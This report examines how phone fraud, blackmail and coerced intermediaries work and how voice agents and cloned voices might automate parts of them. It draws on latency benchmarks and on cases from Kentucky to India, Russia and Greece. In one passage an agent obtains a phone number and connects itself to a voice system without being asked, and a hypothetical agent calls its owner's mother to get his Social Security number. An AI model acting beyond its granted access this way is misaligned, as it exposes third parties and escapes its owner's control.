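# AI Phone Calls, Online Action and Coerced People in Fraud and Blackmail

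## How phone fraud and blackmail work, and where a language model fits

Phone fraud, also called voice phishing or vishing, is crime in which a caller lies to someone to get money, passwords or access to an account. In phone blackmail, the caller threatens that something bad will happen unless the person pays. Both crimes existed before software could talk, and both have always needed a lot of labour, because someone has to call and persuade the victims, and someone has to handle the money afterwards.

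Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text in reply to text. They can hold a phone conversation when connected to speech software, and they can fill in forms, send email and buy things when given access to a browser. They could therefore do some of the criminals' work, though much less at some stages of the crime than at others.

### The five stages

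A typical case runs through five stages: choosing a target, making contact, applying pressure, getting the act done and collecting the money.

The organiser usually chooses the targets, and may buy names, phone numbers and leaked personal details from a supplier. Some gangs dial at random instead. A hired caller then makes contact. In large operations, the caller may be one of hundreds in a scam compound, a guarded site where workers, often trafficked, run online fraud under threat. The same caller generally pressures the victim too, sometimes passing them to a colleague who plays a supervisor or a police officer. This may take only minutes in a fake bank call, but a "digital arrest", in which fake officials keep the victim on a call and forbid contact with anyone else, can last for days.

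The caller nearly always talks the victim into carrying out the act itself, because the caller cannot walk into the victim's branch, approve a payment in the victim's banking app or see the one-time code that the bank sends to confirm a login or payment. Money mules then collect the stolen money and pass it on, through their bank accounts or by hand. Organisers prefer to stay away from this stage because it leaves bank records and camera footage.

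### Deceived, paid and coerced helpers

A human intermediary is a person other than the organiser who carries out part of the crime. Intermediaries may be deceived, paid or coerced, and the same person can be each of these at different times. For example, a man answers an advertisement for a "payments assistant" and forwards transfers through his own account, believing that the employer is real. After a few weeks he guesses where the money comes from but keeps taking his commission, which makes him a paid accomplice. When he tries to stop, the organiser threatens his family, and he carries on under coercion. He does the same thing at the bank throughout, but his guilt and the help he needs change. In common-law countries, the doctrine of innocent agency applies to the first weeks. Under this doctrine, a person who uses someone unknowing to commit a crime counts as its principal, as if he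 had committed it himself.

Victims become intermediaries because they have something the organiser lacks, such as a code, an account in good standing or the ability to go to a bank in person. A woman who moves her savings to a "safe account" on a caller's instructions is the victim of the fraud and also carries out its fourth stage. Someone who has lost money to a fake romantic partner may later receive other victims' transfers on that partner's behalf.

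Fraud and blackmail differ in why the victim obeys. Fraud depends on a false belief and fails if the victim learns the truth in time, whereas a blackmail victim may understand the situation perfectly and still pay because of the threat. (English law uses "blackmail" for unwarranted demands with menaces in general. Americans more often say "extortion" and keep "blackmail" for threats to expose a secret.) Many phone crimes combine the two. In virtual kidnapping, the caller falsely claims to be holding a relative, perhaps using a voice clone, which is synthetic speech that sounds like that particular person. The victim can expose the lie by reaching the relative on another phone, but no similar check removes the threat from a blackmailer who has a real compromising photograph.

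### How a voice agent works

A voice agent is a language model joined to speech software so that it can hold a live spoken conversation. Most practical systems, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), are cascades, meaning chains of separate programs. A single exchange goes like this:

1. A detector listens for silence and judges whether the person has finished speaking.
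2. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
3. The language model receives that text along with its instructions and the conversation so far. It produces either a reply or a request to use a tool, which is a function that the surrounding program offers, such as looking up a record or submitting a web form. The program runs the tool and returns the result to the model.
4. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound.

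*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind that haggle with trucking companies over freight rates. The agents had four tools: one checked a price before the agent said it, one supplied compensation other than money, and two ended the call with or without a deal. Only the price tool held the shipper's upper limit of 21,000 pesos, so the model could not reveal it.

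The alternative to a cascade is one model that takes in sound and produces sound. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says it moved toward this design because the steps of a cascade add up to a delay and a transcript loses tone and pacing. Its earlier speech models still waited for silence before answering, and OpenAI says they could treat a short pause or a background noise as the end of the speaker's turn. Its newer model, GPT-Live, listens while it speaks. Developers can pair it with a text model that does the harder reasoning in the background.

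Delay matters because people answer one another quickly. Across ten languages, the most common gap between two speakers is under a fifth of a second. Popoca Moran and colleagues played the same 47 recorded lines to three agents, in 77 calls each, and timed the wait at the listener's end. The median was 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live and 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for two cascades. Using a tool added roughly another second. OpenAI advertises 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, which matches the model's own timestamps. Most of the remaining delay came from sending audio to OpenAI's service and back, and the test excluded any delay from the telephone network. Tasks that need several tools in a row take even longer. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured delays from 4.25 seconds for the fastest of six systems to 10.12 seconds for the slowest.

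A fraudulent call depends on rushing the listener, and a long silence gives them time to think. Silence is a poor sign that the caller is a machine, though, because human bank staff also go quiet while a screen loads.

In the freight test, the two cascades misheard 5 to 6% of words but about 13% of the sums of money. GPT-Live misheard 1.5% of words and 2.9% of sums. A listener can guess a lost syllable in an ordinary sentence from the words around it, but can hardly do so with a price, a surname or a six-digit code. The cascades also sometimes treated a polite "ok" as consent. When the trucker murmured it while the agent was still talking, the agent went on to register a deal in 5 of 30 cascade calls and in none of GPT-Live's 15. All the recordings came from one speaker in one language, so the rates may differ for other callers.

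Voice agents have been much worse than text agents at completing whole tasks. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks. The agents completed 31 to 51% of them with clean sound and 26 to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions, while the text model GPT-5 completed 85%. A single misheard name can make an agent fail an identity check, and with it the task. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on banking, insurance, travel and other errands, and the best succeeded in 49% of runs.

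These scores give little reassurance about crime, because the tests demand an exactly correct result, usually in a company's records, while a fraudulent caller mostly has to keep one person talking and can ring the next number when a call goes wrong. The scores are also becoming outdated, as neither test included GPT-Live. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live scores 30 percentage points higher on a benchmark of conversational timing than GPT-Realtime-2.1, one of the systems in *DuplexWorld*.

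### What ordinary products can do

People can now have software make phone calls for them. Google (2025) introduced a feature in the United States that rings local shops to ask what they have in stock and sends the user a summary. A year later, Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced that Tasks, a much broader mode in which Google's assistant Gemini runs errands, was now free in six countries. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reported that calls to businesses are available in all but five US states. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes an example from Woodward, who asked for a car service appointment. Gemini rang two dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a slot in under five minutes. It told the dealership straight away that it was an AI. For purchases,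 Gemini should ask before it clicks "Buy", and the user can set a spending cap.

Google's competitors sell similar calling services. Meta's assistant Muse phones US businesses for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Grok Bot also calls private individuals who have agreed to be called, and Anthropic's Claude can place calls through add-ons from other companies.

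TechSpot's *Google's Gemini can now call businesses for you* reports that businesses hung up during Meta's trial when they realised that they were talking to an AI. Meta then tried human call-centre staff, but that plan failed because of privacy and trouble with some of the operators. Some people hang up if they know the caller is an AI, so criminals have a strong reason not to disclose it.

Personal agents can do more than make phone calls, and they keep working while the user is away. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) notes that they can sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager. OpenAI also plans to give them their own email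 addresses. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

Companies chose to add the approval step, the spending cap and the spoken disclosure, and the underlying technology works without them. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes an agent named Henry, which the app developer Alex Finn built with the personal-assistant software OpenClaw. Overnight, the agent obtained a phone number online and connected itself to a voice system. The next day it kept calling Finn until he picked up, to ask for its next assignment.

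### One bank call, stage by stage

Suppose that Ruth, a retired teacher, hears from "the fraud team" at her bank. The case is invented, but its outline is common.

| Stage | What happens to Ruth | Could a model do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Her name, number and bank appear in a leaked customer list | Yes, once it has the list |
| Making contact | Her phone rings and a calm voice names her bank | Yes |
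| Applying pressure | The voice tells her that a thief is emptying her account | Yes, with uncertain success |
| Getting the act done | She reads out a one-time code, and £8,000 leaves her account | No: it needs Ruth |
| Collecting the money | A student receives the £8,000, withdraws it and hands over the cash | No: it needs the student |

The first "yes" is only true if somebody has already stolen the list. The second is fairly well supported. Finn's agent found its own phone line, and Gemini can run several calls at once, which no human caller can do. For the third, it is still unclear how often people comply with a machine. Researchers have been measuring this over complete calls since 2024.

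In the fourth stage, a model with a browser could type the code into the bank's website faster than a person could. But it needs Ruth to get the code, which the bank sends to her phone so that nobody can log in without her. Mishearing also does the criminal the most harm at this stage, because one wrong digit makes the login fail, and a "fraud team" that has to ask twice sounds less like a bank.

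The criminals need the student to collect the money because banks require identification to open an account and someone has to pick up cash in person. Cryptocurrency reduces this need somewhat. A victim can send coins to an address with no name attached, and software can move them on from there, but someone often has to pass an identity check to convert them into spendable money. A language model could also write the job advertisement that drew the student in and then message him his instructions, which would replace the human recruiter but not the mule.

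### Who directs the model

In Ruth's case, a criminal chose the aim and used the model to pursue it. Used this way, the model is equipment, like an automatic dialer, and the blame lies with the person using it.

A model can also choose deception or threats without such direction, as a way to finish a lawful task from its owner. Finn's agent did nothing wrong, but by Bhatt's account it got the phone number and made the call on its own initiative, and other agents have gone further in tests and incidents. Bhatt imagines a more troubling case. An agent applying for a credit card needs its owner's Social Security number, which American lenders use to identify people. The owner is in a meeting, but the agent has learned from old messages that his mother knows the number and usually answers her phone, so it calls her. No one in this case is a criminal, but an attacker who broke into the agent could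 have it make the same call, and the mother could not hear the difference.

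## People forced to act by a voice on the phone, from the 1990s to now

Callers without AI have persuaded people to give up their savings, hide from their families, strip-search a colleague and set fire to public buildings. Any estimate of what language models add to phone crime has to start from what human callers could already do.

### The strip-search calls

From 1994 to 2004, a man called fast-food restaurants and shops, mostly in small American towns, said he was a police officer, and talked managers into strip-searching an employee. More than 70 such calls were reported in 30 states. He succeeded more than 30 times at McDonald's alone, according to the Kentucky Court of Appeals ruling in the best-documented case, *McDonald's Corporation v. Ogborn* (2009).

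That case began shortly before 5 pm on 9 April 2004 at a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. The caller told Donna Summers, an assistant manager, that an employee had stolen a purse, and Summers thought his description fitted Louise Ogborn, who was 18. Summers let Ogborn choose between being searched in the office and being arrested, then took away her clothes and phone. The caller wanted a man to watch Ogborn, so Summers fetched Jason Bradley, a cook. Bradley talked to the caller for several minutes, told Summers that the situation was unacceptable and went back to work.

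The caller then had Summers send for her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work there. Nix spent nearly two hours in the office, mostly alone with Ogborn, and followed the caller's instructions, which included sexually assaulting her. After he left, Summers brought in a maintenance worker, Tom Simms. He and several colleagues recognised the call as a fraud, and it ended after more than three hours.

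WHAS11's *The highly publicized strip-search hoax that stunned a Kentucky community* recounts that the caller was at a pay phone in Florida, more than 600 miles away. He could not punish anyone in the building. Every expert in the lawsuit attributed the staff's behaviour to a strong human instinct to obey perceived authority. Bradley refused, and later Simms did too, but a single refusal did not stop the caller because he could ask the manager to find someone else.

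Criminal courts sentenced Nix to five years in prison and Summers to probation for what they did in the restaurant, according to News On 6's *Woman Awarded Millions After Strip Search*. Summers had entered an Alford plea, which lets a defendant accept a conviction without admitting guilt. Prosecutors charged David Stewart, a Florida security guard, with making the call, but a jury acquitted him, so no court has established who the caller was.

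Ogborn also sued McDonald's. The company's legal department had documented the earlier calls, but management had not warned its restaurants, and the appeal judges accepted that a warning would have prevented more calls. A jury awarded Ogborn about $6.1 million. It also treated Summers as a victim, although she was convicted for her part in the search, and awarded her $1.1 million for emotional distress. The appeal court upheld most of this in 2009 but cut Summers's punitive damages from $1 million to $400,000, as Overlawyered noted.

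### Students told to stage their own kidnapping

In the simplest virtual kidnapping, the caller rings the family while the supposed hostage is out of reach, and the hostage takes no part. In a more elaborate version, the callers first take control of the "hostage" and have that person produce evidence of the supposed kidnapping.

Police in two countries described this version within a week of each other in 2018. Vancouver Police (2018) warned that callers had targeted two students from China in one weekend. The calls sometimes appeared to come from the Chinese consulate's number. The caller said there was a warrant for the student's arrest in China, or that the Chinese police needed help with a case, and eventually persuaded the student to make a video pretending to be held captive. The student then hid from the Canadian police in a motel or short-term rental while the family received the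 video and a demand for money. Chang (2018), in *Students targeted*, discussed a similar warning from the Australian Federal Police. The police called the scam new, but Chang pointed out that Chinese and Taiwanese people had been falling victim to scams of this kind for much longer.

The student believes that contacting home would break the law or endanger someone, and the parents cannot reach the student to check the story. Hu Zhiwei, a Chinese police official, told state media that the scheme exploits the difficulty of communicating over such a distance and deceives both student and parents, China Daily reported. Sydney police, who had received four reports in a month, said that callers also told students their relatives in China would come to harm if the students disobeyed. One family paid $270,000, according to SBS's *Inside the scam coercing scared students into faking their own kidnappings*.

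The scheme was still working in 2026. Lo (2026), in *Scammers posing as police dupe 42 mainland students in Hong Kong*, wrote that Hong Kong police received 164 reports of scammers posing as mainland Chinese officials in the first three months of the year, with losses of HK$289 million (about US$37 million). Mainland students made 42 of those reports. Most such cases involve no staged kidnapping. The student who lost the most, a 22-year-old man, paid HK$8.21 million into six bank accounts to "prove" his innocence.

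红星新闻's *21岁中国女留学生遭心理操控，诈骗父亲130万元* (2026), a Chinese report on a Thai police press conference, describes how a gang manipulated a 21-year-old woman studying in Hong Kong into defrauding her father. She had attended anti-scam courses at her university. On 19 and 20 May her father sent HK$1.4 million to her account, believing she needed proof of funds for her studies. The money then passed through a series of mule accounts to the gang. On 31 May she flew alone to Bangkok, where she bought props, faked injuries and sent the gang photographs and videos of her "captivity". A stranger then demanded another HK$3 million from her father.

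He went to the Hong Kong police, who contacted Thailand. Security footage showed that no kidnapper had entered or left her hotel room, and officers found her alone and unhurt in a second hotel. The Thai police said the callers had posed as government officials and convinced her that she was involved in a legal case. They had told her to cut off contact with her family and hide where she was, according to 每日经济新闻's *犯罪团伙诱骗21岁中国女留学生赴泰国* (2026).

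Another rescue took place in the Thai resort of Pattaya on 14 November 2026. The parents of a 19-year-old student received a six-second video in which the student said "Mum, Dad, I'm safe now", apparently with someone prompting. The gang demanded about 2 million yuan within two hours. When the parents stalled, it extended the deadline to 24 hours and threatened to cut off the student's arm. The parents told the Chinese police, and Thai immigration officers found the student in a hotel 30 minutes later, according to 新京报's *中国留学生赴泰遭“虚拟绑架” 泰方30分钟救出* (2026). The suspected prompter suggests that a "virtual" kidnapping can put victims in real danger once they have travelled to a place the gang chose.

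### Digital arrest in India

In India, callers posing as officials usually keep the victim at home and take the money directly. Ruchika Tandon, a 44-year-old neurologist, spent a week of August 2024 under "digital arrest", a status that does not exist in Indian law. The BBC's *'You are under digital arrest'* says the callers had her take leave from work and kept her under constant surveillance by phone. They told her to transfer all her money to a government account for checking and promised to return it a week later. She paid nearly 25 million rupees ($287,000), including her mother's pension and her grandfather's savings. She learned the truth only after returning to work, when she looked up "digital arrest" online, according to The National (2025).

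Other victims have spent longer under callers' control. BOOM reported on a couple who were kept on video calls for a fortnight, had to ask permission for everything they did, and lost ₹1.05 crore (10.5 million rupees). Some gangs imitate whole institutions. Bar and Bench's *Mumbai woman loses ₹3.71 crore in ‘Judge Chandrachud’ digital arrest scam* reports that a 68-year-old woman lost that sum (37.1 million rupees) in a scam that included a fake online court hearing. The man posing as the judge used the name Chandrachud, the surname of a recent chief justice.

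India publishes unusually detailed figures on this crime. The table combines data from ThePrint's *MHA data shows digital arrest scams are on a decline in India* (2026) with the government's reports to the Supreme Court, as described in SCC Online's *From RBI SOPs to a Call “Kill Switch”* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *21,900 digital arrest complaints registered till Sept* (2026).

| Period | Complaints | Reported losses |
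|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 39,925 | ₹91 crore |
| 2023 | 60,676 | ₹339 crore |
| 2024 | 123,672 | ₹1,918 crore |
| 2025 | 58,239 (court) or 17,264 (ThePrint) | ₹644 crore (ThePrint) |
| January to August 2026 | over 21,900 | over ₹647 crore |

The two counts for 2025 differ too much to be measures of the same thing, and the loss figure for that year goes with the smaller count. Even so, complaints have clearly fallen since 2024. An official told ThePrint that awareness campaigns helped, including text messages and recorded warnings played while a call connects.

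But the fall seems to have stopped during 2026. The court's figure of 16,377 complaints by the end of June is about 2,730 a month, and complaints continued at about that rate in July and August, with roughly 5,500 more. The average reported loss has also nearly doubled, from about ₹155,000 per complaint in 2024 to about ₹295,000 in 2026. Perhaps the campaigns have mostly saved people who would have lost little, or the gangs now pick richer victims, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

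A few cases have ended in heavy sentences. In July 2025 a court in West Bengal sentenced nine people to life imprisonment for taking nearly ₹1 crore from a retired agricultural scientist, according to The Week's *Bengal court sentences nine to life imprisonment in cyber fraud case* (2025). Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court issues directions to curb digital arrest scams* reports that one federal investigation has found 238 victims and led to searches at 93 places in 16 states. But many of the callers are abroad, and according to ThePrint, arrests of local agents and mules have done little to reduce the fraud.

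The Supreme Court took up the subject on its own initiative in 2025. In August 2026 it told ministries to study a "kill switch" that would limit the length of audio and video calls. Anjum (2026), in *Supreme Court Directs WhatsApp And Other Intermediaries To Inform Measures*, reported in November that the court had ordered WhatsApp and similar services to say what they propose to do.

### Arson and bombings ordered by phone in Russia

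Phone scammers in Russia have used the same false authority to make people commit violent crimes. Meduza's *Arson by proxy* (2023) counted at least 16 cases by April 2023, nearly all of which failed. Mostly older people tried to burn military enlistment offices or banks, without hiding from police or cameras. By January 2025, the independent Russian outlet Mediazona had counted 187 attacks since the invasion of Ukraine: 6 in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 92 in 2024. Sixty-five of the 2024 attacks took place between 13 and 27 December. Most of the people police detained in that wave were pensioners, according to a Russian state news agency cited by The Moscow Times (2024).

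Mediazona's *The police are already looking for you. I'm a scammer* (2025) also examined 45 published verdicts, 24 of which contain detailed testimony. The callers usually took the victim's money first. Posing as bank staff, detectives or officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, they told victims that thieves were after their savings and persuaded them to move the money to a "safe account". They forbade victims to contact relatives. Most victims who realised they had lost the money broke off contact, and only some went on to the second stage, in which the callers asked for help with a secret operation to catch the thieves.

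Olga Morozova, aged 77, went through both stages. After she had sent 800,000 roubles (about $8,000), the caller said that someone had taken out a loan in her name and that criminals were inside an enlistment office. He told her she had to start a fire to cause panic at the entrance so that officers could catch the criminals. On 31 July 2023 she tried to start the fire, and the police detained her on the spot. A court gave her a one-year suspended sentence.

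Mediazona found nobody with a clear anti-war position among the convicted, and several had character references praising their patriotism. Trust in the security services made the callers' story more convincing. In August 2023, the Russian authorities warned that some callers simply threatened people or their loved ones, according to Meduza's *Russian authorities issue warning over phone scammers* (2023). Small Wars Journal's *Scammers, Saps, and Saboteurs* (2026) describes a newer approach, in which callers say that a loan in the victim's name has gone to the Ukrainian army and threaten to give the "evidence" to the police. Donating to Ukrainian groups is a serious crime in Russia.

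The attacks have since become deadly. On Christmas Eve 2025 a car exploded near a Moscow police station as officers approached it, killing three people including the young man inside, who appears to have been following a phone scammer's orders. A bombing in February 2026 killed a policeman and the bomber. In a robbery and murder the following month, callers coerced a 20-year-old footballer into entering a woman's home and killing her, and convinced her 16-year-old daughter that he was a law enforcement officer so that she would let him in.

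It is uncertain who gives the orders. Small Wars Journal judges that Ukrainian state agents very likely carry out or assist the campaign, but accepts that nobody can confidently attribute any particular attack to them. Mediazona leaves the question open and notes that Ukraine's authorities publicly distance themselves from the calls. Russia has run its own phone campaign against Ukraine, relying mainly on payment.

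### Couriers, recruits and captive callers

Gangs can also use their victims as workers. Police in Singapore have described victims who were deceived by scammers posing as officials and collected cash from other victims, believing that they were helping an investigation. Such a courier is sincere, has no criminal record and knows nothing that would lead police to the gang. The courier also makes the lie more believable to the second victim by turning up in person, as the caller promised.

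Japanese gangs recruit strangers through social media advertisements for *yami baito*, or "dark part-time jobs", which promise high pay for vague errands. Applicants send a photograph of their identity card and details of their relatives, as they might for an ordinary job. If they try to back out after learning that the work is fraud or robbery, the organiser threatens to come to the family home.

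The best-known group took orders by phone and messaging app from men in an immigration detention centre in Manila, one of whom used the name "Luffy". In January 2023 its recruits killed a 90-year-old woman while robbing her house in Komae, near Tokyo, and in November 2024 a court sentenced one of them to life imprisonment. In October 2024 Japan's National Police Agency had publicly urged recruits to come forward and promised to protect them and their families. The threat to recruits' families is more credible than the imaginary arrest warrants in the student cases, because the organiser knows where the family lives.

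In scam compounds, the person making the call may be a prisoner. Recruiters advertise office jobs abroad, and the people who accept lose their passports and face beatings if they refuse to work or miss their targets. The UN human rights office estimated in August 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia might be in forced scam work. These figures are rough because outsiders cannot inspect the sites. They also predate several large raids and releases, including the release of thousands of workers on Myanmar's border with Thailand in early 2025.

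Scam compounds supply much of the labour behind digital arrest. The National cites Indian government data that trace more than 40% of these scams to Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. An Indian official told ThePrint that the sites divide the work, with one branch gathering personal data and housing studios while another moves the money into mule accounts. More than 500 people who had worked in the compounds returned to India in 2025. The caller in a digital arrest may therefore be coerced as well as the victim.

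### What held people, and what freed them

| Case | What held the person | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip-search call, Kentucky | A false police officer | Over three hours | Colleagues who saw through it |
| Student in Bangkok | False officials, no family contact | About two weeks | Her father's report to police |
| Digital arrest | A false investigation, constant watching | A week or a fortnight in the cases above | In Tandon's case, nothing until the money had gone |
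| Arson in Russia | False officers, lost savings, invented charges | Nine days in one case | Usually arrest |
| Recruits in Japan | Real threats to the family | Often until the job is done | Arrest, or going to the police |
| Workers in compounds | Confinement and violence | Often months | Release, a raid or escape |

False authority is the most common means of control in these cases, and it usually comes with an accusation. Very few cases involve a real secret. Blackmail of that kind requires a victim who has a secret and a criminal who finds it, whereas a caller can accuse anybody of an invented crime. The Russian callers who threaten to report a donation to Ukraine created the compromising fact themselves. Fear for a relative is the main pressure on parents in virtual kidnappings and on recruits in Japan, and some callers also use it on students they have falsely accused.

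Isolation makes the other kinds of pressure last longer. Ogborn's managers had colleagues a few steps away, and the deception ended the same evening, whereas Tandon had been told to stay at home and was deceived for a week. The people who ended these episodes were mostly outsiders who had not spent hours listening to the caller: a maintenance worker, a father, a hotel's security staff and the police who watched their footage. General knowledge of scams helped less, as the student in Bangkok had taken anti-scam courses but presumably did not connect them with the callers posing as officials.

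### When the coercion is in dispute

People caught committing a crime have a reason to say that someone forced them. In July 2026 a 28-year-old Malaysian man allegedly claimed that loan sharks had kidnapped him and would kill him unless his parents paid RM30,000. Police found him in a budget hotel within a day. *Man stages own kidnapping in Malaysia to trick parents* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he had allegedly staged the kidnapping with guidance from the loan sharks. The money was to settle his debts, and his father had already paid off RM45,000 for him in May. His case outwardly resembles that of the student in Bangkok, who also faked her captivity and asked her father for money. They differed in what they believed and who stood to gain. He may have been both frightened of his creditors and willing to cheat his parents.

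Russian courts have generally treated the arsonists as willing participants. Zhumagul Kurbanova, aged 66, borrowed 200,000 roubles and lost it to people posing as security officials. They then told her it was her civic duty to set fire to an enlistment office, promised her a reward of 50,000 roubles and threatened her with a debt of a million if she refused. Investigators treated the reward as payment for terrorism, and she received ten years in prison. Others who did much the same thing went free. Of the 56 outcomes that Mediazona could trace, 30 were suspended sentences and 13 were prison terms. The outcome depended mostly on whether investigators had chosen a terrorism charge.

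The arsonists' accounts rest largely on their own testimony and deserve some caution, but other facts support them. Many of the arsonists had already lost their savings to the same callers, which makes it less likely that they were willing accomplices. They acted in daylight, in front of cameras, and often stayed on the phone throughout, whereas people who knew they were committing arson would normally try harder to avoid being caught. One woman, Ekaterina Babaeva, live-streamed to the callers while her 17-year-old son threw a petrol bomb. Both believed they were helping the FSB. She was sentenced to 13 years.

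Compound workers present a different problem because some take the job knowing what it is and only later lose the freedom to leave. Proof of outside pressure also does not always settle who is to blame. Nix went to prison for assaulting Ogborn even though he was obeying the caller.

### What automation could add

Human callers have already led people to commit arson, sexual assault and homicide, so a language model does not need to be unusually persuasive to be dangerous in this role. Human callers are limited mainly by time. Small Wars Journal reports that an 82-year-old Russian victim spoke with several scammers in 155 calls over nine days, and treats this effort as a sign of an organised campaign. In a digital arrest, somebody has to keep watch for days. The callers must also be fluent enough to pass for officials, which is one reason compounds seek workers from so many countries.

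A voice agent could reduce all of these difficulties. It can stay on the line overnight, switch languages and hold many conversations at once, and it would not escape and testify as a human caller might. It could also make the second call to the person who might intervene, as the Russian callers did with the murdered woman's daughter. That would weaken the protection that outsiders have provided in most of these cases.

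These savings matter only if people obey a machine as readily as they obeyed these callers. The historical cases cannot show whether they would. They do not even show how often people obeyed human callers, because the records include those who complied but not those who hung up.

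## Cloned voices in fraud and extortion since 2019

A caller who poses as a police officer relies on the victim's respect for the police, while a voice clone lets the caller pose as someone the victim knows, such as a daughter or an employer. A clone can also imitate the person a doubtful victim would call to check the story, and such outsiders have stopped many phone crimes. Reports of criminals using clones go back to 2019. In most reported cases, people still did nearly all the talking, and the clone supplied a few seconds of crying, an order or a word of reassurance.

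### What a clone needs

For much of the 2010s, a good copy of a voice took hours of clean recordings, because engineers trained the speech software on that one speaker. In 2018, researchers at Google described a system that learned how voices differ by training on many speakers. It could then imitate a new voice from a few seconds of audio, though the match was imperfect. In 2023, Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, which was trained on 60,000 hours of English speech and needed a three-second sample.

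*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the security company McAfee also made a usable clone from three seconds of speech, with an "85% match" to the original. That percentage does not measure how many listeners the clone would fool. Many people have posted far more than three seconds of speech on social media.

Criminals do not need technical skill either. Arshad also describes a March 2025 assessment of six commercial voice-cloning products by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. Four let the researchers clone a voice from publicly available audio, and only required users to tick a box confirming that they had the right to do so. The companies behind the other two had taken steps to make cloning without consent harder.

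Some software turns typed words into a recording in the cloned voice. Other software converts the caller's speech as he talks, so he can answer questions. A short sample captures the sound of a voice but not the speaker's memories, nicknames or habits of speech, which may be why criminals often keep the cloned part of a call brief.

### Three early cases

In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from a man who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller told him to pay €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. The money went to an account in Hungary and then to Mexico and elsewhere. In a later call he was asked for a second payment, but he had become suspicious and refused. The case became known through the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, which told The Wall Street Journal that the caller had used AI software.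 The executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, though a talented mimic could have produced both.

In January 2023, Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, answered her phone and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then came on the line and demanded $1 million, which he later reduced to $50,000. DeStefano paid nothing, because people around her made other calls and found within minutes that the girl was safe. The idea that software had made the voice came from a 911 operator, who had not heard it but told one of these people that the call sounded like a known AI scam.

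The largest of the early cases involved video. In early 2024 a finance worker at the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message about a payment and suspected it was fraudulent. He then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Arshad notes that all of them were fakes and that the worker paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). Hong Kong police said they believed the criminals had downloaded videos of the real staff in advance and used AI to add voices, which would mean that none of the fakes could have answered an unexpected question.

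### How anyone knows that a voice was cloned

The best evidence that a call used a cloned voice is a recording that an expert has examined, or an account from the person who made the clone. Both exist for a recorded message, unrelated to fraud, that thousands of New Hampshire voters received by phone in January 2024. It used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. People saved the message, analysts traced it to a commercial cloning service, and a magician said someone had paid him to make it.

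Fraud cases seldom produce evidence this good, because victims rarely record calls. Usually the only evidence is a statement by police or prosecutors. Investigators may have seized phones or computers and know more than they publish, and prosecutors must prove their charges. But officials often announce that a gang "used AI" without saying how the police found out, and prosecutors may not have to prove it, because the charge may not depend on the use of AI.

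A victim's belief is the weakest evidence that a voice was cloned, because a frightened parent may find even a stranger's crying convincing. Virtual kidnappers used screaming accomplices and recordings long before cloning was practical, and some parents revealed their child's name by calling out to the voice.

### Cloned relatives

On 18 September 2026 Greek media reported that police had broken up a ring that cloned the voices of its victims' relatives. Skai.gr's *ΕΛ.ΑΣ.: Εξαρθρώθηκε σπείρα που χρησιμοποιούσε AI για να κλωνοποιεί φωνές συγγενών* (2026) describes a gang of managers, callers and collectors that had existed since at least early July. Officers arrested two of the collectors, aged 23 and 25, in the Athens suburb of Nea Ionia, just after they allegedly took valuables worth about €30,000 from a home. The case file covers four more people.

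Human callers posed as staff of the electricity network or a phone company, and mostly talked about installing a fibre-optic connection. If the victim hesitated, the callers suggested checking with a relative and asked for that person's number, according to Madata.GR's *Εξαρθρώθηκε οργάνωση που χρησιμοποιούσε τεχνητή νοημοσύνη για απάτες με κλωνοποίηση φωνών* (2026). They then rang the relative under another pretext. That short conversation evidently gave them a voice sample, and they used a clone of the relative's voice to overcome the victim's doubts.

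Police estimate that the ring made over €1 million, while the offences in the case file account for just over €120,000. No published breakdown shows how much of the estimated total came from calls that used a cloned voice. The relatives can confirm that they never gave the reassurance, which proves that someone imitated them, but the police statement is the only source for the claim that software was used.

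Other Greek gangs have stolen as much or more with the same methods, apparently without cloned voices. To Vima reported on one that took over €280,000 in at least 40 frauds. Its callers also posed as electricity staff and sent others to collect the valuables. Another ring, active from about December 2025, took around €1.29 million from 41 people in a few months, according to Millet News' *Phone scam ring busted, €1.3m stolen* (2026). Cloning may still have won over some hesitant victims.

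Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, believed the caller's story until the end. A man called her in May and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. She heard a crying voice say that it loved her and was scared, and then the man cut it off. He ordered her to leave the house and not speak to anyone. Over five hours, she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He then sent her to a grocery store to meet her daughter. When her daughter wasn't there, Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work all day.

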